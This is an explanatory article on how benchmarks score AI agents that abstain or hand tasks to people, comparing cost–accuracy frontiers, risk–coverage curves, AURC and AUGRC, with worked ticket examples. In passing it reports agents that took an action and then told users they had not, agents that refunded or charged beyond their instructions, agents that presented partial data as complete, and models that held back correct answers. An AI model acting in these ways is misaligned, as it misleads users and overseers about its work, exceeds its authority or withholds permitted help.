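# How to score AI systems that abstain or escalate to a person

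## What abstention and escalation are, and what a score has to record

An AI agent is a language model with tools for looking things up and changing records. When a customer asks such an agent for a refund, it can settle the request correctly, whether by paying the refund or refusing it; settle the request wrongly; abstain, which means declining to deal with the request and doing nothing more; or escalate, which means passing the request to a clerk, who then has to deal with it. Almost any test can score the first two outcomes, but there is much less agreement on how to score the other two. The scoring rule matters to anyone choosing between systems, because a system that hands over its hard cases and one that guesses at them can score the same under one rule and very differently under another.

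*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests almost exactly this situation. Agents work for an imaginary shop and an imaginary airline, and a second language model plays the customer. The airline's policy allows any cancellation within 24 hours of booking, or when the airline itself has cancelled the flight. After that, business passengers can always cancel, while economy passengers need travel insurance that covers their reason. The booking software does not check these rules, so an agent that overlooks them can cancel a trip it shouldn't. Under the policy, the agent must deny requests that break the rules, and may transfer the customer to a human agent only if the request falls outside what the AI agent can do, for instance because the passenger has already flown one leg of the trip.

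### Kinds of non-completion

People use "abstain", "refuse", "defer" and "escalate" loosely. For scoring, the differences matter because only some of these actions leave work for a person.

When a system abstains, it declines to answer or act, and nobody else receives the task. A customer who asked for a refund, for example, still has no decision and must start again somewhere else if she wants one. When a system escalates, it passes the task to a person, who then has to finish it. The system's log may look much the same in both cases (no refund issued, conversation closed), even though only the escalation creates work for a clerk.

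A clarifying question is neither an abstention nor an escalation, because the agent keeps the task. If it asks which of two bookings a customer means, answering takes her a moment and the agent carries on. The policy that Yao and colleagues wrote often requires the agent to ask. Before making any change to a booking, it must list the details and get an explicit yes.

If the policy does rule out a refund, refusing it is the correct completion of the task, though from outside it can look like an abstention. Nobody has anything left to do unless the customer complains. When a cheap model passes its hard cases to a larger, more expensive one, the handover adds to the computing bill but takes none of a person's time unless the larger model also escalates.

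Published work draws these distinctions differently, so the "abstention rates" in two papers may measure different things. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on language models, defines abstention as refusing to answer a query because the query has no clear answer, the model lacks the knowledge, or an answer would violate human values such as safety or privacy. Under this definition, a model abstains both when it declines to answer because it is uncertain about a fact and when it refuses a dangerous request.

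*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should carry out one task and abstain from the other, which contains a single planted reason to hold back, such as a missing detail or two records that contradict each other. The paper counts both an explicit refusal and a clarifying question as a correct abstention, but not a silent halt, where the agent takes no harmful action but never tells the user that anything is wrong. Silent halts made up 17.8% of the runs in which the agent should have abstained. Giving them partial credit left the ranking of the models essentially the same. The stricter rule still seems better for a support desk, because a customer who hears nothing does not know that her refund is stuck.

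The same experiment also produced a rarer and worse outcome. In 2.6% of those runs, the agent took the critical action and then told the user that it had not. A grader who reads only the final message would record a success, so Liu and colleagues also check the log of tool calls when a task involves changing something.

Reasons for stopping also differ in whether more confidence would remove them. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) separates three: a required piece of information is missing, the agent cannot confirm the state of the records, or nobody has authorised the step. In this scheme, the agent pauses and then asks a targeted question, makes one limited check, or hands off to a person with a full account of what they need to decide. Only missing authority would remain however confident the agent became. An agent can be certain that a refund is due and still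 have no permission to pay it, so no gain in accuracy would make it right to go ahead. An escalation is therefore warranted if it was the right choice given what the system could know and what it was allowed to do.

### Credit and cost

Any score gives each outcome a credit for what it is worth and a penalty for what it uses up or damages. Evaluation designers seldom write out both for every outcome. Any value they leave out counts as zero, often without readers noticing.

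The most common omission in scoring is credit for abstention. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) examines four well-known benchmarks for language models: MMLU (exam questions), HellaSwag (completing a passage), HumanEval (programming) and GSM8K (school arithmetic). None of them gives credit for abstaining, and a wrong answer also earns nothing, so "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong guess.

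When agents are tested, outcomes that share a score of zero can differ much more. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), a project that runs many agents through nine benchmarks under common conditions, points out that tests of web-browsing agents give zero both to an agent that abstains and to one that leaks the user's credit card details. It also describes conflicting instructions about how to abstain. AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, tells the agent to return a blank if it cannot find the information, but the software around the model told it to return an answer and set a separate field to "false". Some models then put their explanation for abstaining in the answer field, which lowered their accuracy. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026), which examines the airline results on the same leaderboard, finds that a grader also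 returns zero when it skips an episode. A zero in the results may therefore mean a wrong refund, a sensible handover or an episode that nobody graded.

A score can also make the opposite error and give credit for doing nothing. In τ-bench, the test by Yao and colleagues, an episode earns 1 if the final database matches the single expected one and the agent's replies contain any required information, and 0 otherwise. Transferring to a human does not change the database. So when a task requires no particular reply, an agent that only transfers earns 1 if the database should stay the same and 0 if it should change, whether or not the transfer made sense. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), an audit of such tests, found that an agent that returns at once without doing anything scored 38% on the airline tasks and 6% on the retail tasks. The audit gives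 the example of a request to refund a non-refundable ticket. The agent should look up the booking and deny the request, but an agent that never reads the message leaves the database in the same correct state. τ-bench has been revised since its release, but *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, reports that it still contains tasks that are unsolvable or have no single right outcome.

Scores also tend to leave out the work of the person who receives the escalation. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) uses a standard method from medical imaging, in which the classifier keeps the cases where it has the highest confidence and defers the rest, and the error rate covers only the cases it kept. This is a reasonable measure of the classifier, but it omits the labour of whoever has to read the deferred smears. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo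 and Ju, 2026) includes that labour. Its model assigns a penalty to each escalation for the human's labour, a larger penalty to each wrong action, and none to a correct action. The extreme case the paper mentions, an agent that always escalates, shows why the labour penalty is needed, because such an agent makes no errors of its own but never reduces anyone's workload.

Wen and colleagues offer a fuller record by sorting results into five cells. If the system should have answered, it may have answered correctly, answered incorrectly or abstained; if it should have abstained, it may have done so or answered anyway. Unlike a plain success rate, this separates good abstentions from needless ones, but it doesn't record what happens next. A ticket that a clerk settles in a minute and a ticket that nobody looks at again would both count as abstentions.

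### One model at three settings

The following invented example lets us compare scoring rules on identical behaviour. A company receives 1,000 support tickets, and a screening step decides which ones its model answers and which go to a clerk. The model costs $0.20 for each ticket it answers, and the screening step is free.

| Setting | Answered by the model | Right | Wrong | Escalated | Model cost |
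|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 800 | 200 | 0 | $200 |
| B | 700 | 665 | 35 | 300 | $140 |
| C | 400 | 396 | 4 | 600 | $80 |

*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) gives exact definitions of the quantities that describe such a system. The paper is about classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories, but its definitions also apply to tickets.

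Coverage is the share of tasks that the system answers or carries out itself. It is 100% at setting A, 70% at B and 40% at C. Selective risk is the error rate among those tasks. It is 20% at A, 5% at B (35 errors in 700 answers) and 1% at C. Generalised risk is the number of those same undetected errors as a share of all tasks, handled or not. It is 20% at A, 3.5% at B (35 errors in 1,000 tasks) and 0.4% at C. Generalised risk equals selective risk multiplied by coverage.

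Which of the two risks applies to a customer depends on whether she has already received an automatic reply. Under setting B, a reply she has already received has a 5% chance of being wrong. Before she writes in, the chance of an undetected error by the model is 3.5%, because her ticket may go to a clerk instead. Neither figure includes the clerk's mistakes.

The system abstains or escalates when its probability of being right is below the confidence threshold. Raising the threshold moves the company from A towards C. Traub and colleagues call it the rejection threshold and allow any confidence score in place of a probability. A language model that chooses when to escalate behaves as if it had a threshold, even if nobody has written one down. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju estimate this threshold as the level of accuracy at which the model escalates half of its decisions.

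The counts can also be used to compare the effects of each increase in caution. Suppose that the model would give the same reply to a given ticket at every setting, and that C escalates everything B escalates plus 300 more. Then the first 300 escalations, from A to B, remove 165 wrong answers and 135 right ones. The next 300, from B to C, remove 31 wrong answers and 269 right ones. In this second step, clerks handle almost nine tickets that the model would have got right for every additional error they get a chance to catch. That may be worthwhile for large refunds but not for lost-password tickets, and the counts alone are not enough to judge. Each of the 269 escalations may still have been warranted at the time, because it was not yet known which of the model's replies were right.

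Researchers and evaluators have taken five approaches to scoring systems that abstain or escalate. The first compares completed tasks with running cost to find the cost–accuracy frontier, the line through the systems that no other system, or random mix of systems, beats on both. The second plots the error rate against coverage to show how many errors remain at each level of automation. The third deducts points for a wrong answer and fewer, or none, for an abstention. The fourth measures performance in money, using a price of error (what the user would pay to avoid one wrong result) and a price of escalation (everything one escalation costs the user, including the person's time, the delay and the person's own errors). The fifth scores the final result after a person has acted, regardless of who did the work.

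## Scoring completed tasks against running cost

An evaluator can compare completed tasks with running cost without knowing much about who will use the systems. She counts the tasks each system finished correctly, adds up what the model's provider charged, and plots accuracy against cost. A task the system declined or escalated counts as not completed, the same as one it got wrong.

### The case for giving abstention no credit

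A benchmark may deliberately give no credit for abstention. A capability test should show what a system can do, and a system that hands a refund to a clerk hasn't shown that it can settle refunds. If systems earned points for escalating, a developer could raise the score just by making the system escalate more often. τ-bench already shows this danger, since an agent that does nothing passes many of its airline tasks.

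Giving credit for escalations would also mean choosing how much, and the right amount doesn't depend on the system. The three settings in the ticket example complete 80% (A), 66.5% (B) and 39.6% (C) of the tickets. If each escalation earned half a point, B would lead with 81.5%, ahead of A with 80% and C with 69.6%. If it earned 0.4 of a point, B would drop to 78.5% and A would lead. A and B tie at 0.45 of a point, and whether an escalation is worth more or less than that depends on the company's clerks and customers. People who run pharmacies and people who run games shops may read the same public leaderboard, and its maintainers can't guess a weight for errors that suits both. They can, however, measure running cost from the provider's bill. The chart therefore plots completed tasks against running cost, and each reader decides how much to pay for accuracy.

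The chart has to include cost because developers can raise accuracy by spending more. When a task comes with a check, such as test cases for a program, a developer can let the model retry until an attempt passes. In a ranking by accuracy alone, the resulting gain would look like progress. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024), the starting point for this way of charting agents, gives the example of AlphaCode, a programming system. Its accuracy rose from close to 0% to over 15% with 1,000 retries, and to over 30% with a million.

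### Building the frontier

Kapoor and colleagues compared three published programming agents (LDB, LATS and Reflexion) with much simpler ones on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. The published agents run the code that the model writes and, if it fails the example tests, debug it, explore alternatives or have the model reflect on the failure. One simple agent retries the same request up to five times. Another, "warming", does the same while raising the temperature, which controls how much the model's output varies. A third starts with a small, cheap model and moves to more expensive ones whenever the code fails a test. They call this third agent "escalation", but it passes work only to other models, never to a person.

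The construction has four steps:

1. Run every agent five times on all the problems, and take its mean accuracy and its mean total cost.
2. Plot each agent as one point.
3. Remove every dominated agent, meaning one that some other agent beats on both cost and accuracy. The paper requires a significant difference, so that one lucky run does not knock out a rival.
4. Join the remaining points with straight lines, and remove any agent that falls below a line.

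The fourth step relies on randomly mixing agents. Suppose one agent has cost c₁ and accuracy a₁, and another has cost c₂ and accuracy a₂. A user who sends each task to the first agent with probability p, and otherwise to the second, pays p·c₁ + (1 − p)·c₂ on average and gets an average accuracy of p·a₁ + (1 − p)·a₂. As p goes from 0 to 1, these values trace the straight line between the two points. If a third agent falls below the line, some mix of the other two is more accurate at the same average cost. The paper's frontier excludes GPT-4 without agent software for this reason. In the ticket example, a company that tossed a coin for each ticket to choose between settings A and C would pay $140 and complete 59.8% of tickets on average. Setting B also costs $140 but completes 66.5%, so it stays on the frontier.

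The results support measuring cost, because an accuracy table alone would not have shown how much more some agents cost to run. The paper found no significant difference in accuracy between warming and the best published agents, but Reflexion and LDB cost over 50% more than warming, and LATS cost over 50 times more.

The chart shows the cost of running the agent, which recurs with every task. Kapoor and colleagues separate it from the fixed cost of tuning an agent beforehand. In an experiment with questions that need several Wikipedia look-ups, they searched for shorter prompts and cut GPT-3.5's running cost by 53% at similar accuracy. The savings covered the cost of the search after 1,350 tasks. Companies may run an agent millions of times, so the running cost usually matters far more than the fixed cost.

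The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) applies the same construction much more widely. Kapoor and colleagues tested nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, scientific research and customer service. The 21,730 runs, each a single attempt by an agent at one task, cost about $40,000. HAL's software logs each call to a model and calculates its cost from the tokens used (the fragments of text that providers bill for) at September 2025 prices. Some benchmarks cost thousands of dollars per model, so most of HAL's points come from a single pass through the tasks rather than the mean of five passes.

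HAL also adds a point at the chart's origin, with zero accuracy and zero cost, because a user can always choose not to deploy an agent. Without this point, the cheapest system always stays on the frontier, because nothing costs less. With it, the frontier also accounts for running an agent on only some of the tasks. Suppose a weaker model could handle the 1,000 tickets for $40 and get 10% of them right. Using setting C on a random half of the tickets would also cost $40 but would complete 19.8% of the full 1,000, so the weaker model drops off the frontier. The first segment of the frontier always runs from the origin to the system that completes the most tasks per dollar.

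### What HAL found, and how far to trust it

HAL's most expensive run reached the frontier on only one of the nine benchmarks. On Online Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, one combination of model and agent software cost $1,577 and another cost $171, but their accuracy differed by only two percentage points. In 21 of 36 comparisons, paying for a higher reasoning setting left accuracy the same or lowered it.

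The individual steps along a frontier are much less certain. Srinivasan and Menzies (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, rebuilt costs and results from HAL's public logs for seven benchmarks. They kept every run that was more accurate than all cheaper runs, then compared each one's accuracy with that of the next cheaper run they had kept. Of these 35 steps, 27 were unresolved, meaning the difference could have been chance. In one comparison on 48 software bugs, a $170.78 run fixed seven more than a $34.16 run, and even this gap could have been chance. All six steps on the airline tasks were unresolved. An unresolved step means that 50 or so tasks are too few to show a difference, not that the two agents are equally good.

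Published costs can also be wrong. Srinivasan and Menzies recalculated one published cost of $489.29 as $41.76, because the original figure had mishandled the discount for text that the provider had already stored. HAL's paper acknowledges that its figures for this coding agent ignore such discounts. Prices also change after publication. OpenAI has cut the price of o3 by 80% since its release, which would move the model far to the left along the cost axis.

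The newest models in HAL's paper, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, came out in August 2025. Princeton University's *HAL* website now lists 26,597 runs and includes some later models, such as Claude Opus 4.5. Running Opus 4.5 with different agent software raised the top score on CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing scientific papers, from 51.1% to 77.8%. Grading by hand put the score at 95.5%, and the team declared the benchmark solved. The team has since paused adding new models to the leaderboard so it can measure reliability, including consistency, robustness and safety. It bases this evaluation on a 2026 paper by Rabanser and colleagues, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. HAL's frontiers are therefore a poor guide to which system to buy today, but they still show how the scoring rule treats an agent that abstains.

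### Abstentions on the leaderboard

HAL used a language model to search the agents' logs for behaviour that the scores do not capture. It notes that an abstention and a leaked card number both score zero, and the airline logs contain close parallels. One agent charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer whose budget was $1,000. Another refunded $200 for a delayed flight when the instructions allowed $100. Both agents used a prompt that turned out to contain questions from the test, so HAL discarded the results obtained with it. The test questions in the prompt make the accuracy figures worthless, but the agents still made the wrong payments in the simulated airline. If those mistakes made the tasks fail, each scored zero, as a handover would have on a task that needed a change to the booking.

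The clearest conflict between instructions and scoring is in AssistantBench, the set of web research tasks. Its prompts include an instruction not to guess, but its accuracy score gives no credit for holding back. According to Kapoor and colleagues, the instruction lowered the accuracy of some models, including Claude Opus 4.1. These models held back even when they had found the right information, because they weren't sure it was enough. Kapoor and colleagues think such an instruction belongs in the agent's own software, not in the benchmark's tasks. That makes sense for a test of capability, but a user who will act on the answers also needs to test whether the agent will hold back when it is unsure.

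Other agents ignored the instruction and guessed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was asked for ten years of snowfall data, found only some of the years, and presented an estimate based on them as if it covered all ten. When a review site blocked o4-mini, it gave a figure from memory. Excluding abstentions, the log search flagged a breach of instructions in 45% of successful AssistantBench runs and 67% of failed ones. The paper's example is an agent that found the nearest bar and then said it had wheelchair access without checking. People who reviewed 49 of the flagged runs agreed with 87% of the flags, so the exact rates are uncertain, but many unsupported answers evidently earned full credit.

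The confusion over how to abstain, described earlier, put cautious agents at a further disadvantage. When a grader counts an explanation for abstaining as an answer, it also lowers the agent's precision, the share of its answers that are right, even though abstaining should raise it.

The frontier can leave out a more careful system, as the current AssistantBench results show. On the leaderboard, o3 scores 38.8% for $15.15 and GPT-5 scores 35.2% for $41.69. GPT-5 costs more and completes less, so the third step of the construction removes it. Yet Peter Kirgis, who co-wrote HAL, reported in a September 2025 post on the project's Princeton University site that GPT-5 had higher precision and guessed less often than o3 on this benchmark. The post gives no figures, but a user who can't check every answer might prefer GPT-5 even at the higher price. The 3.6-point gap is also weak evidence that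 o3 is more accurate, because Srinivasan and Menzies could not separate any two AssistantBench runs on accuracy.

### With no credit, guessing beats escalating

The scoring rule rewards guessing. Let p be the probability that the model's answer to a ticket is right. An answer earns 1 if it is right and 0 otherwise, so its expected score is p. Abstaining or escalating earns 0. Answering therefore has a higher expected score whenever p is above zero, and the model does best with no confidence threshold. Benchmarks that give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer also reward guessing.

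A therefore scores higher than B on the 1,000 tickets, even though the model is wrong on most of the 300 tickets that A answers and B escalates. The 135 right answers among them add 13.5 points to A's score, and the 165 wrong replies sent to customers don't lower it. A would still have scored higher than B if the model had got only three of the 300 right.

Plotting completed tasks against cost discourages guessing slightly, because an answer costs $0.20 and an escalation costs nothing. A costs $60 more than B and completes 135 more tickets, which is about 44 cents per extra ticket. A manager who values a completed ticket at more than that would choose A. The calculation counts each of the 165 wrong replies only as a wasted 20-cent model fee, whether the reply was a mistaken $2,000 refund or an unhelpful answer about a password.

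An evaluator can keep the chart and change what counts as a completed task. *HERA* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 60 pairs of tasks in which one task is feasible and its twin is not. The agent should carry out the first and abstain from the second, so correct abstention earns credit. An agent that always guesses or always abstains would do badly. *HERA* also describes a method for improving the software around a model, which raised success on pairs from 48.3% to 70.0% in held-out tasks. With this software, the smaller GPT-5.6-Luna matched the score of GPT-6-Astra without it, at an estimated 85% lower cost per task. Changing the definition works when nobody could complete the task as set. It doesn't help with a valid refund that the model can't settle but a clerk could, because that ticket is feasible and somebody still has to deal with it.

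### With no cost, escalating looks free

On the cost–accuracy chart, settings A, B and C cost $200, $140 and $80, and all three lie on the efficient frontier. C completes 396 tickets for $80, or about 20 cents each. Going from C to B adds 269 tickets for another $60, about 22 cents each, and going from B to A adds 135 for another $60, about 44 cents each. Since each step up adds fewer tickets per dollar than the one before, no setting falls below a line between the other two. The choice therefore depends only on how much the company wants to spend.

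The score leaves out the 300 tickets that B escalates to clerks and the 600 that C escalates. Each escalation even makes a system look better, because it takes $0.20 off the model's bill. C therefore looks cheapest, although it creates the most work for people.

The screening step does deserve some of the credit. If the company had used A on a random 40% of the tickets and nothing on the rest, it would have paid the same $80 as for C but completed only 32%. C completes 39.6% because the screening step selects tickets that the model is likely to get right. A system can therefore score better on the chart by declining tickets the model is likely to get wrong, but the chart counts only the savings on model fees, not the errors avoided or the cost of the clerks.

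Two arguments in *AI Agents That Matter* support counting clerks' time as a running cost. The paper defines variable costs as those that recur each time someone runs the agent. A clerk's time qualifies because the company pays for it with every escalated ticket, but the paper counts only tokens. It also warns that stand-ins for cost can mislead a buyer. One developer had compared models by their number of active parameters, which are the parameters a model uses to process any one token. By that measure, Mixtral 8x7B looked about as expensive as Llama 2 13B, but one provider charged twice as much for Mixtral. For a company that wants its tickets settled, the model's bill is a similar stand-in for the full cost, and it becomes less accurate as the system escalates more tickets. The later work still omits clerks' time. The costs that Srinivasan and Menzies rebuilt leave out human review, and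 the comparison in *HERA* uses the cost of calling the model.

A makes 200 errors, B makes 35 and C makes 4. If the evaluator counts only errors, an agent that always escalates scores best because it makes none.

Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Balanced Accuracy*, put this into a formula. They tested models that look at drone photographs of power-line equipment and answer "normal", "defective" or "cannot judge". The cost of a false alarm serves as the unit. In that unit, a missed defect costs ρ and an abstention costs κ, because a person then has to review the photograph. The average cost per photograph, or risk, is

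R = π_D(ρβ + κγ_D) + π_N(α + κγ_N)

Here π_D and π_N are the shares of all items that are defective and normal. The miss rate β is the share of defective items that the model labels normal, and the false-alarm rate α is the share of normal items that it labels defective. The rates γ_D and γ_N are the shares of defective and normal items, respectively, on which the model abstains.

If κ is zero, both abstention terms vanish, so turning a miss or false alarm into an abstention lowers the risk. The lowest possible risk is zero, which a model reaches by abstaining on every photograph, although Zhang and colleagues write that a model can lower its apparent risk "without limit". If κ is above zero, a model that always abstains has a risk of exactly κ, which accounts for having a person look at every photograph.

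Two of the tested models, a small one and a larger one from the same family, show the effect in practice:

| Model | Defects called normal | Normal items called defective | Defects left unjudged | Normal items left unjudged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-2B | 0% | 70.1% | 20.1% | 25.8% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 63.3% | 0.6% | 1.8% | 1.2% |

The small model called none of the 766 defective items normal, but it left one in five of them for somebody else to judge. Its miss rate alone would therefore make it look perfectly safe. If review is free, the small model has the lower risk of the two models when a missed defect costs more than 1.8 times as much as a false alarm. If a review costs as much as a false alarm, that threshold rises by half, to 2.7. The small model can still come out ahead because it avoids misses. The share of defects in the test matters more than the cost of review. It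 was 37.9%, far above what inspectors find on real production lines. At 1%, a missed defect would have to cost about 109 times as much as a false alarm for the small model to come out ahead with free review, or about 148 times as much if each review costs the same as a false alarm.

Zhang and colleagues use balanced accuracy as their headline measure. It is the average of the share of defective items and the share of normal items that a model labels correctly, so an abstention counts as an error. Two models can therefore get the same score when one misses defects and the other asks for a review. They also trained three models on examples in which "cannot judge" was never the right answer. Afterwards, these models stopped abstaining altogether, but they also judged items much more accurately.

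### When the chart can start at zero

HAL includes the origin, zero accuracy at zero cost, because a user can always decline to deploy an agent. Whether declining is free depends on what happens to the task. Suppose a museum considers using an agent to write descriptions of photographs that nobody had planned to catalogue. Without the agent, the photographs stay undescribed and nobody pays anything. The origin describes this outcome correctly, and an abstention on one photograph leaves the museum where it was. The same is true of a HumanEval problem, since nobody is waiting for the program.

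At a support desk, by contrast, 1,000 customers still want an answer if the company doesn't deploy the model, and clerks have to give it. The point for "no system" should therefore show what the clerks cost and how many tickets they settle correctly, which probably puts it much higher and further to the right on the chart than the origin. Mixing a system with nothing also stops making sense. The weaker model in the earlier example dropped out because the company could use C on half the tickets and leave the rest unanswered, but a support desk would lose something by leaving 500 customers without an answer.

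A system that escalates every ticket is at the origin of HAL's chart, because it completes no tickets and, if screening is free, costs nothing to run. A system that abstains on every ticket is at the same point, even though clerks may settle all 1,000 tickets in the first case and nobody settles any in the second. No other system can dominate either one, since none can cost less than zero.

Even though HAL's leaderboard compares AI systems only with one another, the cost of human work still affects the comparison. It would cancel out if every system left the same number of tasks to people, but setting A leaves none, B leaves 300 and C leaves 600.

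Some tasks fall between the museum and the support desk. A software team may have a long list of minor bugs, some of which it may never fix. If an agent declines one of them, nobody has to drop other work, but users live with the bug for longer. A zero for declining is roughly right if the bug is trivial, but badly wrong if the team has promised a customer a fix by Friday.

For the support desk, the horizontal axis should include what each escalation costs the company. Once that cost exceeds the $0.20 an escalation saves in model fees, A becomes the cheapest of the three settings and C the most expensive. Deleting the origin would not fix the problem, because A, B and C would all still be on the frontier.

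## Plotting errors against the share of tasks answered

Setting A answers all of the tickets and gets 20% wrong, while setting B answers 70% of them and gets 5% of those answers wrong. Which is better depends on how much a wrong reply costs the company, which benchmark maintainers don't know. Researchers in selective classification, the study of classifiers that may decline to answer, therefore leave that cost out of the score. They report the error rate at every level of coverage and let each user pick the level that suits her.

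Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, explain why a single score is not enough to compare models that abstain. Any score over all questions has to value an abstention relative to a right and a wrong answer. Plain accuracy treats it like a wrong answer, while the hallucination rate, the share of all questions answered wrongly, treats it like a right one. In their example, one model attempts only 5% of the questions and is right on 99% of those, while another attempts 80% and is right on 90%. The second model has the higher accuracy (72% against 4.95%), but the first has the lower hallucination rate (0.05% against 8%). Neither score shows which model is better at choosing when to abstain, because the second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions on which it was most confident.

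### Tracing the curve

To draw the curve, an evaluator needs the system's answer to every task, a confidence score for each answer, and a record of which answers were right. She then works through four steps:

1. Have the system answer every task, including those it would normally decline.
2. Sort the answers from most to least confident.
3. Set the confidence threshold so high that only the top answer passes, and record the coverage and the error rate.
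4. Lower the threshold one answer at a time until every answer passes, recording both figures each time.

For N tasks and a threshold τ, the two kinds of risk count the same errors and differ only in what they divide by:

selective risk = (wrong answers with confidence of at least τ) / (answers with confidence of at least τ)

generalised risk = (wrong answers with confidence of at least τ) / N

On the selective risk curve for the tickets, C has 1% risk at 40% coverage, B has 5% risk at 70% coverage, and A has 20% risk at 100% coverage.

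If the screening step picked tickets at random, selective risk would stay at about 20% at every coverage. The distance between that flat line and the actual curve shows how well the step separates right replies from wrong ones. Generalised risk would still fall as coverage fell, because the model would answer fewer tickets. The hallucination rate can also fall just because a model answers less, since it is the generalised risk at whatever coverage the model has. Comparing systems at equal coverage removes this problem, and the two risks then always rank them in the same order.

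A language model that decides for itself when to abstain has no threshold to move, so it gives one point instead of a curve. Zhang and colleagues compare such a model's risk with the risk on another system's curve at the same coverage. They tested TruthRL, which trains a model to decide when to abstain, on nine pairings of a model with a set of factual questions. On average, the original model had got 84.3% of the questions that the trained model declined wrong. The figure was 84.6% when the researchers instead withheld the original model's least confident answers, using the best of three confidence scores. Zhang and colleagues conclude that TruthRL's remaining advantage came from better answers, not from better abstentions, a distinction that a comparison of overall scores would have missed. The same method could be used to compare a support agent that decides for itself when to transfer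 a customer with a rival system, as long as the rival has a usable confidence score.

### Reducing the curve to one number

Developers who want to know whether a new confidence score improves on an old one often need a single figure. The usual choice is the area under the risk–coverage curve, or AURC. If r(c) is the selective risk at coverage c, then

AURC = ∫₀¹ r(c) dc

*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) explains that with N tasks and no ties in confidence, coverage moves in steps of 1/N. The area under the curve is then the average of N selective risks, which are the error rates for the most confident answer, the top two, and so on up to all N. A smaller area is better.

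This average weights errors very unequally. If the most confident answer is wrong, the first error rate in the average is 100%, the second is at least 50% and the third at least 33%. An error on the least confident answer affects only the last error rate. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, derived the exact weight of an error as −ln(1 − G), where G is the share of tasks on which the system is no more confident than on this one. The weights average 1 over all tasks, so AURC is the ordinary error rate with more weight on errors in confident answers. Among 1,000 tickets, an error on the most confident reply counts about 11 times as much as one in the middle of the ranking.

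In the ticket example, AURC depends heavily on how confident the model was in a few wrong replies. If errors are spread evenly among the tickets between one setting and the next, AURC is about 0.054. If the four errors at setting C are instead the model's four most confident replies, AURC rises by a third to 0.072, although the company would see the same results at settings A, B and C.

### Why AURC can rank systems the wrong way

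Traub and colleagues object that AURC averages selective risk over all thresholds, although selective risk only makes sense at a fixed threshold. Selective risk is measured only on replies already sent, but someone judging the whole system cares about every incoming ticket. The average therefore doesn't measure what that person needs to know, and it gives confident errors too much weight.

A system can therefore get worse at both answering and ranking its replies by confidence, and still get a better AURC. Suppose models X and Y each answer ten tickets. X gets eight right, and its two errors are its most and least confident replies. Y gets seven right, and its errors rank fourth, fifth and sixth in confidence. Across all pairs of one right and one wrong reply, X gives the right one more confidence in 50% of cases, and Y in only 43%. Yet Y has the better (lower) AURC, 0.259 against 0.303,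 because X's most confident reply is wrong.

Traub and colleagues replace selective risk with generalised risk and take the area under that curve, which they call AUGRC. For answers that are simply right or wrong, it depends on only two quantities:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · a · (1 − a) + ½(1 − a)²

Here a is the accuracy when the system answers everything. AUROC measures ranking quality as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Raising either a or AUROC while holding the other fixed always lowers AUGRC, so the reversal between X and Y cannot happen. X scores 0.100 and Y scores 0.165. AUGRC can also be read directly as the share of all tasks that end in an undetected error, averaged over every coverage from zero to one.

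For the tickets, generalised risk is 0.4% at C, 3.5% at B and 20% at A. Joining these points and the origin with straight lines gives an AUGRC of about 0.042. At 80% accuracy, a perfect ranking would give 0.02 and a random one 0.10, so the screening step achieves most of the possible improvement over a random ranking. The corresponding AUROC is about 0.86. Moving the four errors at setting C to the top of the ranking raises AUGRC by only 2%, whereas it raises AURC by a third.

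To check whether the choice matters in practice, Traub and colleagues then ranked 13 confidence scores on six image datasets, once by AURC and once by AUGRC. The three best scores changed on five of the six datasets. Both sets of rankings were stable across 500 resampled versions of each test set, so the differences are unlikely to be due to chance.

A change in ranking does not show which ranking is right, but one of their cases gives some evidence. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, one method was more accurate than another and ranked its answers better by confidence, yet AURC placed it second. Four of the better method's 446 errors were among its most confident answers, and these four caused the early peaks in its curve that increased the area. The researchers looked at the most confident errors of both methods and found that the photographs were ambiguous or had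 the wrong label. In such cases AURC may give a system a worse score because of mistakes in the labels.

One argument for AURC is that very confident errors matter to some users, because no threshold they could reasonably set would catch them. A user who would automate only the three tickets in ten that the model is most confident about would get no errors from model Y and one from model X. But she would see this on either curve at 30% coverage, and doesn't need an average that also covers the other settings.

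### Later work on the two areas

Some AURC researchers now agree with part of the criticism. In *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration*, Zhou, Gruber and colleagues (2026) write that AURC gives extremely large weights to high-confidence examples, although the order among those examples usually means little. Three of the paper's four authors also worked on the 2025 derivation of the weights. To address the problem, Zhou and colleagues average only over thresholds in the low-confidence region, so the weight stops rising once confidence passes a chosen level. They use the result to train models whose stated confidence matches their accuracy, and do not propose it as a new benchmark score.

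When two systems have the same accuracy, differences in AUGRC depend only on AUROC, so both measures must rank the systems in the same order. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), a study of rare-disease diagnosis, compares two confidence scores calculated from the same predictions, so their accuracy is the same. It therefore reports AUROC and does not treat AUGRC as an independent check. AUGRC adds more information when the systems differ in their answers as well as their confidence.

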